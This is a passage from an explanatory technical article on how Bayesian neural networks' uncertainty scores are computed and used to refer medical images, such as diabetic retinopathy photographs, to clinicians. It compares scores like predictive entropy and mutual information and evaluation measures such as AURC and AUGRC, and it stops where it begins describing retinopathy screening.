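# Using the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks to refer medical images, slow robots and hand over driving

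## How a network's uncertainty is computed and turned into an action

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fixed value for each. An ordinary network, called deterministic here, has one set of weights and gives one answer for each input. A Bayesian neural network gives an answer for each set of weights drawn from the distribution, and how much these answers disagree is a clue to how far the prediction can be trusted. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used this disagreement to decide when a clinician should look at a medical image, a robot should slow down, or a driver should take over driving.

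All these uses follow the same steps. The network processes an input, such as a photograph of a retina, several times with different weights and produces several predictions. A formula reduces these to one number, the uncertainty score. A rule then chooses an action by comparing the score with a threshold or weighing it against a penalty. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2021), by Band, Rudner and colleagues, applies these steps to an eye disease caused by diabetes. If the score is below a threshold γ, the system keeps the automated diagnosis; otherwise it refers the image to a medical expert. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018), by Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, a simulated car alerts the operator when a camera frame gets a high score. A robot's controller can respond more gradually, lowering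 the speed as the score rises. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), by Gal and Ghahramani, suggested an earlier and simpler example, a post office that sorts letters by zip code and passes the uncertain ones to a person.

### Why one output can be confident and wrong

A classification network usually ends in a softmax function, which turns a raw score $f_k$ for each class into positive numbers that add up to 1:

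$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

These numbers look like probabilities and may be usable as such for inputs that resemble the training data. But the softmax only compares raw scores with one another, so whenever one score is much larger than the rest, its output is close to 1, whatever made that score large. Gal and Ghahramani illustrate this with a curve fitted to data from a narrow interval. The curve keeps rising outside the interval, so the softmax assigns class 1 a probability of 1 at a point far from any of the data. Many other curves fit the data about as well but take quite different values at that point, and a deterministic network uses only one of them.

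Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the observation mathematically in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. ReLU units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function on each. Almost any input, if scaled up far enough, enters a region that extends to infinity, where the gaps between the raw scores grow in proportion to the distance. The largest softmax output therefore tends to 1, so a rule that rejects inputs with a low softmax output will not reject these. The theorem assumes unbounded inputs, but pixel values lie in a fixed range, so experiments are needed to determine whether networks are overconfident on medical images and camera frames.

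In a small experiment, Gal and Ghahramani trained a network on handwritten digits and gave it twelve images of the digit 1, each rotated further than the last. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the remaining five as 7. They then ran each image through the network 100 times with random changes to the network's units. The softmax outputs for the middle images varied widely, in some cases over the whole range from 0 to 1, so a single run could have classified one of these images as 5 with high confidence.

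### A distribution over the weights

The Bayesian remedy is to keep every set of weights that the data leave plausible. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights $w$ before training. The training data $D$ then turn the prior into the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$$

Weights that explain the data well gain probability and the others lose it. To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

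$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of practical size, because there are too many weights and the integral has no closed form. Working systems replace the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ and average over samples from it.

Mean-field variational inference makes $q$ an independent Gaussian for each weight. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, gave a practical way to train it. Their method looks for the $q$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. That amounts to minimising

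$$\mathrm{KL}[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)]$$

The first term penalises distance from the prior, and the second penalises a poor fit to the data. Each training step draws noise $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, sets every weight to $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, runs the network, and adjusts the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ by ordinary gradient descent. The network has twice as many parameters because each weight has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value.

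Monte Carlo dropout, the method of Gal and Ghahramani, is cheaper. Dropout began as a trick for training: at each step a random selection of units outputs zero, which keeps the units from relying too heavily on one another. Engineers normally switch it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani left it on. They argued that training with dropout already amounts to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. On this reading each random pattern of silent units is a draw from an approximate posterior. The procedure has four steps:

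1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way, for example with each affected unit having a 50% chance of being off.
2. At prediction time leave dropout on and run the same input through the network $T$ times, with a fresh random set of silent units on each pass.
3. Average the $T$ outputs. The mean is the prediction.
4. Measure how much the $T$ outputs differ. The spread is the uncertainty score.

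When a network predicts a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, Gal and Ghahramani compute its uncertainty as the variance across passes plus a constant for noise in the data. They used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. Michelmore and colleagues used 128 passes per camera frame and still kept up with a simulator that sent about six frames a second. The passes are independent, so they can run in parallel, and later methods avoid the repetition. Using dropout this way appeals to hospitals and robotics laboratories because a network that already has dropout layers needs no retraining.

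Bayesian neural networks are usually compared with deep ensembles. To build one, engineers separately train several deterministic networks, typically five to ten, and average their outputs as if each came from one pass through a Bayesian network. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed the method as a non-Bayesian alternative, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a de facto gold standard.

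### Two kinds of uncertainty and three scores

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) popularised the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty that is used throughout this literature. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is about the model itself, and additional relevant training data would reduce it. Because the two have different remedies, a clinic should retake a blurred retinal photograph but send a sharp one to a specialist if it shows a condition missing from the training set.

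Write $p_t$ for the output of pass $t$ and $\bar p$ for the average over all $T$ passes. With two classes, $p_t$ can stand for the probability of disease alone, and the simplest score is the standard deviation across passes:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - \bar p)^2}$$

Predictive entropy works for any number of classes $c$ and measures total uncertainty:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log_2 \bar p_c$$

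It is zero when the averaged prediction puts everything on one class and largest when all classes are equally likely. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the single passes:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Researchers conventionally read the subtracted term as the aleatoric part of the total and $I$ as the epistemic part. Mutual information came into use as a way to choose which examples to label next. Houlsby and colleagues, in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), looked for the inputs on which the predictions of plausible parameters differ most.

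The scores distinguish a hypothetical image for which four passes through the network each give a probability of disease of 0.5 from one for which they give 0.02, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.98.

| Four passes | Mean | Standard deviation | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.02, 0.98, 0.02, 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 1 bit | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |

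For the first image, every version of the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. For the second, every version is nearly certain, but the versions split evenly between the two classes, so half of them must be wrong. Predictive entropy is 1 bit in both cases. The standard deviation and mutual information are zero for the first image and large for the second, because both measure how much the versions disagree. The squared standard deviation $s^2$ also has its own decomposition, in which $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ equals the average of $p_t(1-p_t)$ plus $s^2$. For the second image, this gives 0.25 = 0.02 + 0.23.

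### What predictive entropy measures when there are two classes

Most referral studies reduce the task to two classes, such as "refer to an ophthalmologist" and "no referral needed". The probability of one class then fixes the probability of the other, so predictive entropy depends only on the averaged score $\bar p$. It peaks when $\bar p$ is 0.5 and falls symmetrically on both sides. Ranking cases by predictive entropy is therefore the same as ranking them by how close $\bar p$ is to 0.5, regardless of how much the individual passes vary around that average. Wimmer and colleagues state more generally that entropy depends on the distribution of predictions only through its mean.

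A deterministic network can also rank inputs this way, by how far its single softmax output is from 0.5. With predictive entropy as the score, a Bayesian network can change the ranking only because its average output $\bar p$ differs from that single output. The change is sometimes useful. If the deterministic output is 0.99 and four passes of the Bayesian network give 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.23, the average is 0.80 and the entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.72 bits. However, four passes of 0.80 each would give the same entropy without any disagreement between them.

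If a two-class system becomes more accurate after referring the cases with the highest predictive entropy to a clinician, the gain shows that averaged scores near 0.5 are wrong more often than scores near 0 or 1. It does not show that the system measured epistemic uncertainty or picked out unfamiliar images. To support that claim, a study would have to refer cases by mutual information or standard deviation and compare the result with referral based on how far a deterministic network's score is from 0.5.

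The choice of uncertainty score can change which of two patients is referred first. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) ranks retinal images by standard deviation and shows two examples. The network correctly called one image healthy, with a mean predicted probability of disease of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14. It wrongly called the other diseased, with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27. Ranking by standard deviation would refer the misclassified image to a doctor first, but ranking by predictive entropy would refer the correctly classified one first, because its entropy is 0.94 bits and the other's is 0.90.

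Predictive entropy can still be a good score for referral, even though it isn't purely epistemic. Band and colleagues deliberately chose total uncertainty because noise in an image can cause a wrong diagnosis, as can gaps in what the model has learned. Some evidence supports their choice. With a dropout network and 30 passes on retinal images, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports 0.249 for entropy and 0.425 for mutual information on a measure of selective prediction where lower is better. It attributes the difference to information in the aleatoric part that purely epistemic scores leave out.

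Mutual information also has problems as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If the passes spread evenly from 0 to 1, which many statisticians would take to express complete ignorance, mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of the passes give exactly 0 and the other half exactly 1. Wimmer and colleagues consider this a flaw, and mutual information does seem to measure conflict more than ignorance. Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), add that mutual information only estimates how far predictive entropy would fall if the model received unlimited new data. In their experiments, the estimate could be far off when training data were scarce, even for models simple enough to allow exact Bayesian inference.

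### From a score to a decision

The simplest rule sets a threshold on the uncertainty score. A clinic with limited staff can instead fix the share of cases it refers to experts, called the referral rate, and send them the cases with the highest scores. The model decides the remaining cases by itself, and a retention curve plots its performance on them against the share of cases retained.

A more principled approach, recommended by Bickford Smith and colleagues, is to start with the decision and its losses and derive the measure of uncertainty from them. For referral, suppose a missed disease has a loss of 20, a false alarm 4 and an expert's review 1, and assume for simplicity that the expert is always right. If the predicted probability of disease is $\bar p$, calling the patient healthy has an expected loss of $20\bar p$, and calling the patient diseased has an expected loss of $4(1-\bar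 p)$. The rule that minimizes expected loss declares the patient healthy when $\bar p$ is below 0.05, declares disease when it is above 0.75, and refers everyone in between.

That referral zone is lopsided because a missed disease does more harm than a false alarm. No single threshold on predictive entropy can reproduce it, because entropy is the same for probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The calculation also doesn't use the spread of the passes. If $\bar p$ were a reliable probability, disagreement among the passes would add nothing to this decision. The practical reason to look at disagreement is that $\bar p$ is often unreliable, especially on inputs unlike the training data. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that an action can be optimal under a model's probabilities even when those probabilities are wrong, and that only a check against outside evidence can reveal the error.

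### Why the approximations can understate uncertainty

Disagreement is informative only if the draws from $q$ differ about as much as draws from the true posterior would. Mean-field variational inference falls short of this because it treats the weights as independent. If the true posterior is Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best independent Gaussian gives weight $k$ the variance $1/(\Sigma^{-1})_{kk}$. As *Beyond prediction* (2015) explains, this variance is never more than the true variance $\Sigma_{kk}$, and equals it only if the weight is uncorrelated with all the others. For two weights with a correlation of 0.9, each approximate variance is 19% of the true one.

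The posterior of a large network also has many separate peaks, each a different way of fitting the data. Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) proved in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* that when the components of a distribution are far enough apart, the mean-field approximation can put most of its probability mass on one of them. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) uses this concentration to explain why Bayesian networks have consistently trailed deep ensembles in benchmarks.

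Dropout has related weaknesses. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, acknowledge that variational inference, the principle behind dropout's Bayesian reading, can severely underestimate uncertainty. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that in networks with one hidden layer, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input if dropout is not applied to the inputs. So however wide the gap between two clusters of training data, the variance inside it cannot exceed the larger of the variances at its two ends. Mean-field networks obey a similar bound along certain lines in the input space. Near-exact inference on the same network showed higher uncertainty in the gap, so the low uncertainty comes from the approximation, not the Bayesian model.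 Deeper networks can in principle represent the missing uncertainty, but in the paper's experiments training often failed to produce it.

Experiments with dropout differ on whether uncertainty rises outside the range of the data. When Gal and Ghahramani extrapolated a series of carbon dioxide measurements, the uncertainty grew with distance from the data for ReLU units but levelled off for tanh units, whose output saturates. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) found in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* that dropout failed to reproduce the rise shown by Gaussian processes and other Bayesian networks, both beyond the data and in the gaps between them. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) call the method mainstream in medical imaging but question whether it approximates the intended posterior at all. On test problems with a known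 exact answer, its predictive distribution gave the true model zero probability.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in Bayesian linear regression, an approximation that understates the variance of the weights can still overstate the variance of the predictions, and does so where the training data are concentrated. If uncertainty scores were too high on familiar cases and too low on some unfamiliar ones, a referral system would send the wrong cases to the expert.

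### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The inputs may look different, the classes may occur in different proportions, or the same input may need a different label. Band and colleagues included two examples in their benchmark. In the first, they train a network on retinal photographs from an American collection and test it on photographs from India, which come from different patients and cameras and contain more noise. The proportions also differ, with 73.7% of the American images showing no retinopathy, compared with 49.3% of the Indian ones. In the second, they train the network only on eyes with at most moderate disease and test it on severe cases, some of which have signs, such as bleeding inside the eye, that never occur in milder cases.

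Distribution shift can make referral less reliable, because engineers normally choose the threshold on data like the training data. If uncertainty scores rise on unfamiliar images, the system refers more of them to the expert, as intended, and the expert's workload grows. If the scores stay low while the error rate rises, the referral rate barely changes and the system issues the additional errors as automated diagnoses.

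## Measuring what referral gains

Referral raises a model's accuracy on the cases it keeps only if the model is wrong more often on the cases it refers. Researchers check this by simulating referral at every possible rate on a test set with known diagnoses.

### The retention curve and its reference lines

To draw the retention curve, researchers rank the test images by uncertainty and score the model on all of them. Then they remove the most uncertain image, score the model on the rest, and repeat until one image is left. A clinic that can send a fifth of its images to experts would read the curve at 80% retention.

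Two reference lines show how good a curve is. One is random referral, which removes errors and correct predictions in proportion, so on average accuracy does not change. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) included this baseline in its tests on retinal photographs. Accuracy under random referral was 84.2% with all images retained and 84.8% with half retained, a difference within the margin of error.

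The upper line belongs to an oracle, an imaginary rule that knows the true diagnoses and refers every error before any correct prediction. If the model's accuracy on all cases is $a$ and the share retained is $c$, the oracle's accuracy on the retained cases is

$$A_{\text{oracle}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

In the experiment by Filos and colleagues, the accuracy of Monte Carlo dropout rose from 84.5% with all images retained to 91.3% with half retained. The oracle would have reached 100%, so dropout achieved a little under half of the possible gain.

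A real score can't be expected to close the whole gap to the oracle. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, divide that gap into several parts, only one of which is bad ranking. Some images are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier gets some of them wrong, and nothing in the image shows which. A network too small for its task, a small test set and distribution shift also widen the gap.

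### From retained accuracy to system accuracy

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images with 90% accuracy, making 100 errors, and a clinic refers 200 of the images. Random referral catches about 20 errors and leaves about 80 among the 800 retained images, so accuracy stays at about 90%. The oracle refers all 100 errors along with 100 correct predictions, which raises accuracy on the retained images to 100%. An uncertainty score that catches 60 errors leaves 40, for an accuracy of 95%.

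That 95% describes only the images the model decides by itself. The accuracy of the whole system also depends on the clinicians:

$$A_{\text{system}} = c\,A_{\text{retained}} + (1-c)\,A_{\text{clinician}}$$

Here $A_{\text{clinician}}$ is the clinicians' accuracy on the referred cases.

| How the clinic picks 200 cases | Errors among them | Retained accuracy | System accuracy if clinicians are right on 95% | System accuracy if clinicians are right on 80% |
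|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| By uncertainty score | 60 | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| By oracle | 100 | 100% | 99% | 96% |

The gain in accuracy over the model alone is the referral rate times the difference between the clinicians' accuracy and the model's on the referred cases. If the 200 images are referred by uncertainty score, the model would have been right on 140 of them, or 70%. Clinicians who are right on 80% of them raise the system's accuracy by only two percentage points, even though accuracy on the retained images rises by five. With random referral, the same clinicians lower the system's accuracy, because the model would have been right on 90% of the referred images.

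Calculating the system's accuracy requires the clinicians' accuracy on the referred cases, which may well be lower than their usual accuracy if images that are hard for the network are also hard for people. A study without clinicians' readings therefore can't report system accuracy, and one that counts every referred case as correct would get 96% in this example. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) instead assigns the deferred images to a separate pathway for review by radiologists and does not count them as correctly classified.

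### Why AUC can fall while accuracy rises

When most patients are healthy, a model can reach high accuracy and still miss much of the disease. Medical studies therefore report sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the model calls diseased, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it calls healthy. Both depend on the cutoff, the predicted probability of disease above which the model calls a patient diseased. Lowering the cutoff raises sensitivity and usually lowers specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity for every cutoff. The area under it, the AUC, summarises the model's performance and equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC is 1 for a model that separates the two groups perfectly and 0.5 for one that guesses.

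Many referral studies plot AUC on the retained cases against the share of cases retained. This curve is harder to interpret than an accuracy curve, because referral changes which patients the model has to tell apart.

Suppose the model retains 100 images, 90 from healthy patients and 10 from diseased ones. It classifies all the healthy patients correctly, detects five of the diseased patients and confidently classifies the other five as healthy, so its accuracy is 95%. The five detected patients have higher scores than all the healthy ones. The five missed patients have scores like those of a typical healthy patient, so they score higher than about half of the healthy patients. The AUC is therefore about (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.5)/10 = 0.75.

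Now suppose these 100 images were left after the clinic had referred 40 uncertain ones. Of the 40, 20 came from healthy patients and 20 from diseased patients, and their scores fell between those of the confident groups. The model was right on 14 of each 20, and within this group a diseased patient scored higher than a healthy one in 75% of pairs.

| | All 140 images | 100 retained images |
|---|---|---|
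| Healthy and diseased patients | 110 and 30 | 90 and 10 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 100% |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Diseased patients the model calls healthy | 11 | 5 |

Referral raises accuracy by seven points but lowers AUC by 0.12. The 20 uncertain diseased patients had raised the AUC because the model scored them above the 90 clearly healthy ones. Once those 20 are referred, the five diseased patients the model confidently misclassified make up half of the diseased patients who remain. Sensitivity falls for the same reason, even though the number of diseased patients sent home drops from 11 to 5. For a screening programme, that number is more informative than AUC or sensitivity on the retained cases, provided clinicians catch the disease among the referred patients.

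Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, observed the effect in real data. When they rejected the cases with the least confident softmax outputs on a credit dataset with 6.7% positive cases, AUC on the accepted cases fell from 0.861 to 0.738 as the target share of accepted cases went from 99% to 75%. They then designed a rule that rejects cases whose scores lie between two bounds, chosen to raise AUC instead of accuracy. With this rule, AUC rose from 0.868 to 0.904 over the same range, but accuracy on the accepted cases was lower than with softmax rejection.

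AUC doesn't always fall when images are referred. In the retinal tests of Filos and colleagues, where 19.2% of the test images showed sight-threatening disease, the AUC for dropout rose from 0.821 to 0.878 when half the images were referred. But two methods with the same referral rate usually refer different patients, so their AUCs after referral are calculated on different cases. A comparison is easier to trust if it also includes how many diseased patients each method retained and how many of those it missed.

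### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Retention curves of two methods may cross, and researchers who want a single ranking average over the whole curve. The literature on this calls the share of retained cases coverage and the error rate among them selective risk. If $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ least uncertain of $N$ cases, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

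A lower area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is better. Random referral keeps the risk constant, so its area equals the overall error rate, which is 0.1 for a model with 90% accuracy. The oracle's area is $1 - a + a \ln a$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy, or about 0.005 for the same model. Subtracting the oracle's area from a method's area gives the excess area, E-AURC, which is meant to measure the quality of the ranking separately from the classifier's accuracy.

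Details of the computation matter when the differences are small. Networks often give many images exactly the same score, so their order is arbitrary. *ShiftGuard* (2026) handles this by using the expected risk under a random order within each tied group. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trains and tests its classifier on five different splits of the data and warns that the area for the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five areas. It is therefore safest to compare published areas within one study.

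### Jaeger and colleagues: judge the score together with the classifier

Another common measure is the failure AUC, which applies the AUC calculation to errors instead of disease. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error is more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct prediction. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that it ignores how many errors there are. Many methods for estimating uncertainty also change how the network trains, and so which errors it makes. A method that makes the classifier worse may get a higher failure AUC because the errors it adds are easy to detect.

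Their example is ConfidNet, an extra network that estimates the probability a classifier has given to the true class. Its inventors reported a higher failure AUC than for Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better (lower) AURC, which reflects both the number of errors and their ranking. The AURC was 0.067 for dropout against 0.073 for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, and 0.0052 against 0.0053 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 difference is too small to be strong evidence for dropout.

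Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure and used it to compare methods from several research communities on six datasets. They also tested the methods on corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes and new classes. No method from the literature beat the simplest score, the largest softmax output, across all these tests. They computed that score both from a single run of the network and from the average of 50 dropout passes, and counted both as softmax baselines.

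Averaging over dropout passes helped on several datasets. On CAMELYON, a two-class dataset of tissue slides for detecting cancer, it lowered AURC from 0.0101 to 0.0069 on images like the training data. Using predictive entropy instead of the largest averaged output gave the same 0.0069, because the two scores rank images identically when there are only two classes. Mutual information gave a slightly worse 0.0074. It also showed no advantage on shifted data, although interpreting it as epistemic uncertainty would suggest one. In these experiments, the benefit of dropout came from the better average prediction, and measuring the disagreement between passes added little.

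Jaeger and colleagues also found a technical fault that weakens the deterministic baseline. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, softmax outputs very close to 1 round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic lowered the AURC of a vision transformer (a type of image network) on CIFAR-10 from 0.0035 to 0.00095 and raised its failure AUC from 0.86 to 0.95. A Bayesian method could therefore appear better than the baseline only because the baseline's scores had been rounded.

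### Traub and colleagues: the generalized area

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found a fault in AURC itself, although some of them had helped to recommend it. An error at rank $r$, counting from the most confident prediction, enters the selective risk at every coverage from $r/N$ upwards, and each time the formula divides it by the number of retained cases. Its total contribution is

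$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=r}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

The first terms of this sum are large when $r$ is small. Among 1,000 cases, an error at rank 1 adds about 70 times as much to AURC as one at rank 900, and more than three times as much as one at rank 100. A few confident errors can therefore determine which method has the smaller area.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of errors left after referral by all cases instead of the retained ones, and they call the result generalized risk. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, the 40 remaining errors are 5% of the retained images, but the generalized risk is 4%. The average generalized risk over all coverages is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Each error counts in proportion to the number of possible thresholds at which it would be retained, so an error at rank 1 counts only about 10 times as much as one at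 rank 900.

Three rankings of 20 predictions show how the areas can disagree.

| Ranks of the errors (1 = most confident) | Accuracy | Failure AUC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 20 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.053 |
| 10 and 11 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 85% | 0.41 | 0.133 | 0.090 |

The model in the last row makes more errors than the one in the top row and ranks them worse, yet has a better AURC, because none of its errors is at the very top. Its AUGRC is worse, as it should be. Traub and colleagues prove that this reversal cannot happen with AUGRC, which depends only on the accuracy $a$ and the failure AUC $F$:

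$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-F)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The formula holds for large test sets, so its results differ slightly from the values for 20 predictions. For a model with 90% accuracy, it gives 0.05 for random referral and 0.005 for the oracle. Each value is the share of all cases that become undetected errors, averaged over every possible referral rate.

They recomputed the rankings of 13 uncertainty scores on the six datasets that Jaeger and colleagues had used, and the top three changed on five of them. On BREEDS, a set of everyday photographs, predictive entropy from dropout fell from fourth place to ninth. Another method, DeepGamblers, trains a network to output a reservation score. On CIFAR-10 it had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking than dropout entropy, but a worse AURC. Four confident errors out of 446 produced the first peaks in the DeepGamblers risk curve,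 and the images behind such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Medical labels can be wrong too, so AURC might penalise a network for disagreeing with a mistaken grader.

On the full test set of CAMELYON, the only medical dataset of the six, the choice of area did not change the rank of any of the 13 methods.

### Later replies

Only some later work has adopted AUGRC. The thyroid study reports it alongside AURC, while Rabanser and Papernot still use E-AURC. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considers AUGRC but keeps E-AURC because AUGRC gives less weight to performance at low coverage, the paper's focus. It also finds that the two measures rank methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

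This defence is reasonable for some uses. If a hospital automates only the tenth of its images that a network is surest about, the errors that harm patients are those at the top of the ranking. A hospital that plans to automate 80% or 90% of its images has less reason to give those errors extra weight.

*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that, by its formula, AUGRC always puts two scores computed from the same classifier in the same order as the failure AUC, because the scores share that classifier's accuracy. AUGRC therefore offers no independent check in that case. It adds information when the classifiers differ, as when a study compares a deterministic network with a dropout average or an ensemble.

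An area under the curve doesn't show how well a method performs at the referral rate a clinic will use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* warns that a method can have a good area because it is best with 50–70% of cases retained, yet be worse than others at 80%, as happened in its dropout experiment. Traub and colleagues suggest computing a partial area when some rates are irrelevant. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules, also reports how many cases a method can retain while keeping the error rate below a target. Choosing that target, and the threshold that meets it, is a separate problem.

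The areas also treat all errors alike. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that no measure based only on the order of right and wrong answers can distinguish systems whose errors carry different losses. The earlier example of a referral rule assigned a loss of 20 to a missed disease and 4 to a false alarm, so 40 retained errors would give a total loss of 800 if all were missed diseases and 160 if all were false alarms. Retained accuracy would be 95% in both cases, and AURC and AUGRC would also be equal if the errors had the same ranks.

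### Why calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs are different tests

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

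Referral at a fixed rate depends only on the order of the scores, and a perfectly calibrated model may not rank images in a useful order. If a model is right on 90% of images and reports 90% confidence for every one, its calibration error is zero, but using its confidence to choose which images to refer is no better than choosing at random. Conversely, halving all of a model's confidence values ruins its calibration but doesn't change its retention curve.

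Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100 with temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's raw scores by a constant before the softmax. It consistently reduced the calibration error but left the gap to the oracle largely unchanged. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the order of the confidences. Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap most, because averaging several networks reorders the predictions. Calibration still matters when a rule uses the predicted probability itself, as the expected-loss rule does.

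Many papers evaluate uncertainty by whether it separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, such as photographs from another dataset. Jaeger and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test if the purpose is to catch a classifier's errors, because a network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 images in the earlier example come from a new camera, and the model is wrong on 24 of them. A perfect detector of the new camera would refer those 200 images and catch 24 of the 100 errors. Retained accuracy would be 90.5%, barely above random referral and well below the 95% achieved with the score that catches 60 errors.

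The two tests agree when an image shows a condition absent from the training classes, because the classifier is then certain to be wrong. In Jaeger and colleagues' experiments, methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best when the new images came from an entirely different kind of dataset. On corrupted images and unfamiliar subtypes, softmax scores did much better. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) gives each input two scores, each with its own threshold, to cover both situations, and extends AURC to test sets that mix familiar and unfamiliar images. The extended AURC uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, so it is an optimistic bound on what a clinic could achieve with thresholds chosen in advance.

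## Referring uncertain retinal images in diabetic retinopathy screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina. It can lead to blindness, but timely treatment can prevent this, so screening programmes regularly photograph the eyes of people with diabetes before they notice any symptoms. In England, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), a trained grader reads every image. A second grader checks those that look abnormal or are too poor to read, along with a random 10% of the normal ones, and a third settles disagreements. The workload grows with the number of people who have diabetes, which makes automation attractive. Large public collections of graded photographs have made retinopathy a common test case for uncertainty-based referral.

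### Two classes and the NHS thresholds

These collections typically use five grades: no retinopathy (0), mild (1), moderate (2), severe (3) and proliferative (4), the stage at which fragile new blood vessels grow. Referral studies usually merge the grades into two classes, healthy and diseased. The diseased class starts at grade 1 under mild onset and at grade 2 under moderate onset. Moderate onset is closer to the decision a screening programme makes, because most patients with mild changes return for their next routine test. It is also easier for a network, because the signs of disease are more pronounced.

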